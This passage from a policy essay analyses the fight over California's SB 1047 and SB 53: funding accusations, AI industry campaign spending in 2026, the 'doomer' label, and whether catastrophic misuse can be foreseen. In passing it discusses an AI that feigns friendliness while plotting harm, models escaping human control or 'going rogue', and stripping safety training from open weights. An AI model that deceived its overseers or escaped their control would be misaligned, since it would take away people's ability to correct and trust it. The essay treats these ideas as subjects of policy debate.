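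Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about making AI beneficial, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Reid Hoffman also defended the company, although he had praised Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

Sacks's theory has some basis, but it fits SB 1047 badly. A company that already tests its models carefully loses less from a testing law than a rival that does not. Jack Clark, the Anthropic policy chief whose post Sacks was answering, had told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". But Anthropic at first withheld its support for SB 1047 and pressed for weaker enforcement, which disappointed safety groups. Because of the bill's cost threshold, its main duties would also have fallen on Anthropic and its largest rivals,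 not on startups.

In early August, OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on the nonprofit Encode and one on Nathan Calvin, who had become its general counsel. Calvin made them public in October, as *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it had been in contact with Elon Musk, who was in litigation with OpenAI. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and had helped draft SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

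Calvin said that OpenAI was using the Musk case to intimidate its critics. He wrote of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were a routine way to gather and preserve evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped finance, does fund Encode, but that indirect connection is far from proof that Musk directed Encode's work. Kwon's explanation also became harder to accept when it emerged that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than people had first realised, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported.

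### The charge in the 2026 campaigns

By 2026 both sides had far more money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. That was 75 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent in 2024. The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First favoured regulation and took money from Anthropic.

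They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Leading the Future's claim that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to buy him the seat. Brad Carson, who ran Public First, replied that it had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave $20 million. On those figures, Anthropic had supplied 40 percent of the money, which justifies questions but does not support the claim that it was the only backer.

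Bores lost in June. The two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Leading the Future had complained about dark money but had itself moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

In September the Trump administration took up the older charge about effective altruism. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Sacks called groups linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner adds that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the movement's money had also helped one of the safety groups' main opponents.

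When Wiener ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress that autumn, his opponent, Connie Chan, accused him of being too close to the AI industry. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, backed him with at least $3 million. *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chan asked at the 13 October debate how voters could trust him to regulate AI "with integrity, and not just placate the industry". Wiener answered that he was the only candidate who had regulated it.

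Wiener won, and Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he attributed Public First's support to his record, saying that no American legislator before him had proposed AI rules and got them passed. He wanted Congress to require testing, audits and a way to shut models down, and these rules would apply to Anthropic too. He also called a new report about Anthropic's use of AI to improve its own AI "very concerning", and said, "We need to slow this down."

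## The "doomer" label and whether catastrophic misuse can be foreseen

Opponents of SB 1047 used the charges about money to question its backers' motives and the word "doomer" to question their judgment. Those who used the word meant that the bill guarded against imaginary dangers. Some of them also raised the serious objection that nobody had good evidence that the dangers were real.

### From science fiction to missing evidence

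By April 2024, opponents were already dismissing the bill's scenarios as fiction. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball (2024) wrote that the bill seemed designed for a small group who saw the spread of AI as an existential risk. He called its references to models that commit crimes by themselves "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that developers would have to engage in "speculative fiction" about nightmares with "no basis in reality".

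In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, from June 2024, Midha (2024) complained of "entirely non-existent concerns" and thought it highly unlikely that AI models would turn into Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made a better argument when he conceded that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but said their methods, such as phishing and deepfakes, would stay the same. He therefore wanted the state to pursue the attackers and spend more on defence, with "zero liability at the model layer".

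The firm's formal letter to Wiener, a16z (2024), did not mention Skynet. It said that developers and auditors had no standard measures of AI safety, and that federal law already made it a crime to build a bioweapon or launch a large cyberattack. It also predicted that executives who had to swear to the size of future harms would list every risk their lawyers could think of, making the lists useless. Four days later, Li (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that no developer could "predict every possible use" of a model. She added that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

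Lofgren put the evidence objection most carefully. In her letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also pointed out that developers had no standardised test to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that there was still a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

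Neither letter calls anyone a doomer, and Lofgren told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quoted her later remark that there was "little evidentiary basis for the bill" and claimed she had been too careful to say that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires".

In his August article, Ball argued that intelligent people had gone wrong because of a "doomer echo chamber", a community that had worried about AI for decades and had its own nonprofits and publications. He wrote that its members relied on ideas such as an AI that pretends to be friendly while planning to kill people, or one that keeps improving itself. This is a serious criticism, because people who learned a belief from one another provide less evidence for it than the same number of people who reached it independently. But most of the harms listed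 in SB 1047 do not depend on either idea. For example, a model could help a terrorist make or use a pathogen without having plans of its own.

### Catastrophe and extinction

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about *Terminator*. Whatever the truth about such risks, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He had in mind new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, which he called "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential) harms". Wiener, Teri Olle and Sneha Revanur all told Lovely much the same.

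A harm can be far smaller than human extinction and still count as critical under SB 1047. Damage of $500 million could be enough, and the 2017 NotPetya malware, which didn't use modern AI, caused an estimated $10 billion. Someone can find human extinction by AI absurd and still think that a model might help a criminal carry out an attack like NotPetya.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years at OpenAI, argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that nobody had to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to support the bill. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.) He said a person who expected AI to quickly escape human control would find the bill nearly useless, "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". Aaronson thought it would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond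 as they had to earlier technologies.

Still, the sponsors' distinction was less clear than they suggested. CAIS existed to reduce the risk of extinction, and the bill did cover serious crimes by models acting with little supervision. In a later interview with Zeff, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener called the conversation about AI "in some ways, existential". His office also published a letter he signed with legislators from other states, which warned about models "going rogue". Critics could fairly say that some of the bill's backers had extinction in mind. But developers would have had to comply with the bill's text, which covered harms far short of extinction.

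### Whether the harm is plausible

The question of whether anyone can foresee catastrophic misuse combines three others: whether the harm is plausible, whether a developer can detect the danger before release, and whether the developer can then prevent the misuse. A person can answer yes to one and no to another, but much of the argument over SB 1047 treated them as one question.

Legislators in 2024 depended heavily on experts to judge whether catastrophic misuse was plausible, because no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover. Wiener cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and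 said some could arrive within years.

The professors also answered the charge that the risks were science fiction. If the risks were unreal, they wrote, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would still have a reason to mind, because they would have to pay for audits, protocols and lawyers even if no disaster ever led to a lawsuit.

Funding matters most here because a legislator who cannot check a claim has to decide how much to trust the person making it.

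Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the next models could seriously help someone carry out a mass attack. An expert then testifies that they could. If the expert is four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the legislator multiplies the odds by four, which makes them 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The legislator then learns that a funder worried about AI pays for the expert's research, and cuts the multiplier to 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent.

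So the funding removes most of the testimony's weight, but the legislator's estimate still ends up above 20 percent. Ignoring the expert would return the estimate to 20 percent. To go lower, the legislator would have to believe that the expert was more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was.

The echo chamber Ball described could weaken the experts' warnings more than the funding does. In the same example, two experts who reached their views independently would raise the odds to 16 to 4, or 80 percent. If the second was repeating the first, the probability would stay at 50 percent. Ball needed to show that Hinton and Bengio were repeating other people's views, but he wrote only that they "lend credibility" to the rhetoric.

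Some of the bill's expert supporters did have funding ties, and Ball could have emphasized them more. Open Philanthropy (2016) records $5,555,550 for a new center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021) records another $11,955,246 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, bringing the total to $17.5 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave CAIS. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators, and Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2 million for the institute, now called Mila. Neither Ball nor From the New World names any such grant to Hinton or Lessig. Astral Codex Ten describes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the bill's celebrity supporters, as a long-time effective altruist.

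These were research grants to universities, and they are weak evidence that anyone bought an opinion. Russell had warned about AI before the first grant to Berkeley, so Open Philanthropy more likely chose him for his views than changed them. Bengio became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk only in 2023, six years after his grant. The 2017 grant also included $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, and Pineau went on to lead AI research at Meta, which opposed the bill. The money probably let people who already worried about AI do more work and be heard more often. Legislators should take that into account, just as they should take into account that LeCun worked for Meta.

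### Whether a developer can detect the danger

Li's point about predicting every use repeated the California Chamber of Commerce's objection. The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered her in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, pointing out that SB 1047 dealt with a few specific harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them.

Lofgren's complaint about the lack of standard tests is harder to answer. Wiener replied that the federal standards agency had published draft guidance, that companies had already promised to run safety tests, and that a legislature that waited for perfectly clear standards would never act. These points were fair, but in 2024 nobody could be sure that the safety tests worked, so a promise to run them offered little assurance.

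After the veto, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz gave the best version of the evidence objection. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that new rules should wait until research had established AI's "marginal risk", the new kinds of danger it adds to those of existing computer systems. He wrote that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that far stronger models had since done little to change the threats people faced.

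Casado at least said what evidence would change his mind. But the safety record of old models is weak evidence about much stronger new ones, and waiting for a bad record means letting an attack happen first. Experiments are an alternative, because they can measure how much a model would help an attacker without anyone getting hurt.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This result gives the sceptics some support, since the models could presumably explain a procedure but beginners still struggled to carry it out. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and it is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

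### Whether a developer can prevent the misuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious customers and cut them off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people run. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave the example of an open model that people were using to make child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade it, which made no difference, and "we can never go back". (*Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article.)

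Li, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz all attacked the bill's shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch". Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener answered that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz read the July draft differently, but the final text largely met the objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. The shutdown duty therefore gave no protection against a dangerous model that was already public, so protection depended on the decision whether to release it.

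The best argument about that decision was in the comments under Aaronson's post. A reader named Nick Moran pointed out that the bill made developers plan for modified versions of their models, including versions combined with other software. An attacker with any amount of money to spend might produce a cyberweapon by attaching a harmless coding model to a search program. Moran did not see how anyone could test for this, even in principle, and the only alternative he saw was never to publish the weights.

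Aaronson replied that removing this clause would gut the bill, because anyone with the weights can easily remove a model's safety training. He imagined a developer whose tests showed that its model could help start a pandemic. The developer trains the model to refuse and publishes it, a second person removes the refusals, and a third uses it to kill ten million people. Aaronson wrote that if the law stopped the developer from publishing in that case, that was "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect".

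Ball had warned that the bill would gradually put an end to the most advanced open models. Aaronson in effect accepted that some of them should never be released, if tests had shown they were dangerous. His example is persuasive because the developer knows what its model can do. Moran's is a harder case because the danger comes from software the developer may never have seen, and under the bill's standard of reasonable care, a court would have had to decide how much the developer should have anticipated.

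Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to control the physical tools needed to make weapons. They argued that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a model online. Controls on laboratory materials are a good idea whatever one thinks of SB 1047, but they do not prevent cyberattacks, which need only computers. Their argument about the law's geographic reach was stronger. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, but a foreign lab could stay out of the state and still put its weights online.

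### Whether the label changed the outcome

The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the "doomer" label. Ball and Chamber of Progress were calling the bill fiction before the Senate first voted on it, but only one senator voted no. Opposition had grown by late August, after the letters from Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz, but both houses still approved the bill easily.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions neither doomers nor effective altruists. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it might miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener about the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

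Newsom's worry that the bill missed some dangers is close to the opposite of the doomer charge, which treats the dangers as imaginary. But he also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", a position similar to Lofgren's. She welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) and repeated that any such framework should rest on "empirical data". Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked evidence "patently absurd" in Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The evidence objection may therefore have influenced Newsom where the name-calling did not, though a veto message is a public justification and would not mention private lobbying by donors.

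The dispute affected how people in AI policy treated one another. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said the bill had become a "litmus test", and that people who opposed it could expect to be less welcome in the AI safety community. Ball softened his tone after the veto. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the safety movement had seen the future coming long before he had, though he still found its ideas about intelligence "often hopelessly naïve". He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency.

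SB 53, which California passed in 2025, took up two of those pieces and kept the focus on catastrophe. The bill defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025), and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the threshold as 50 or more people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers would have dropped this focus if the doomer charge had persuaded them. Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53.

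SB 53 differs from SB 1047 much more in the duties it imposes than in its subject. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, large developers must publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish the results of their assessments, report major incidents to the government and protect whistleblowers. The law holds them to their own commitments but does not provide for anyone to verify what they report. Newsom said it "does a little, not enough".
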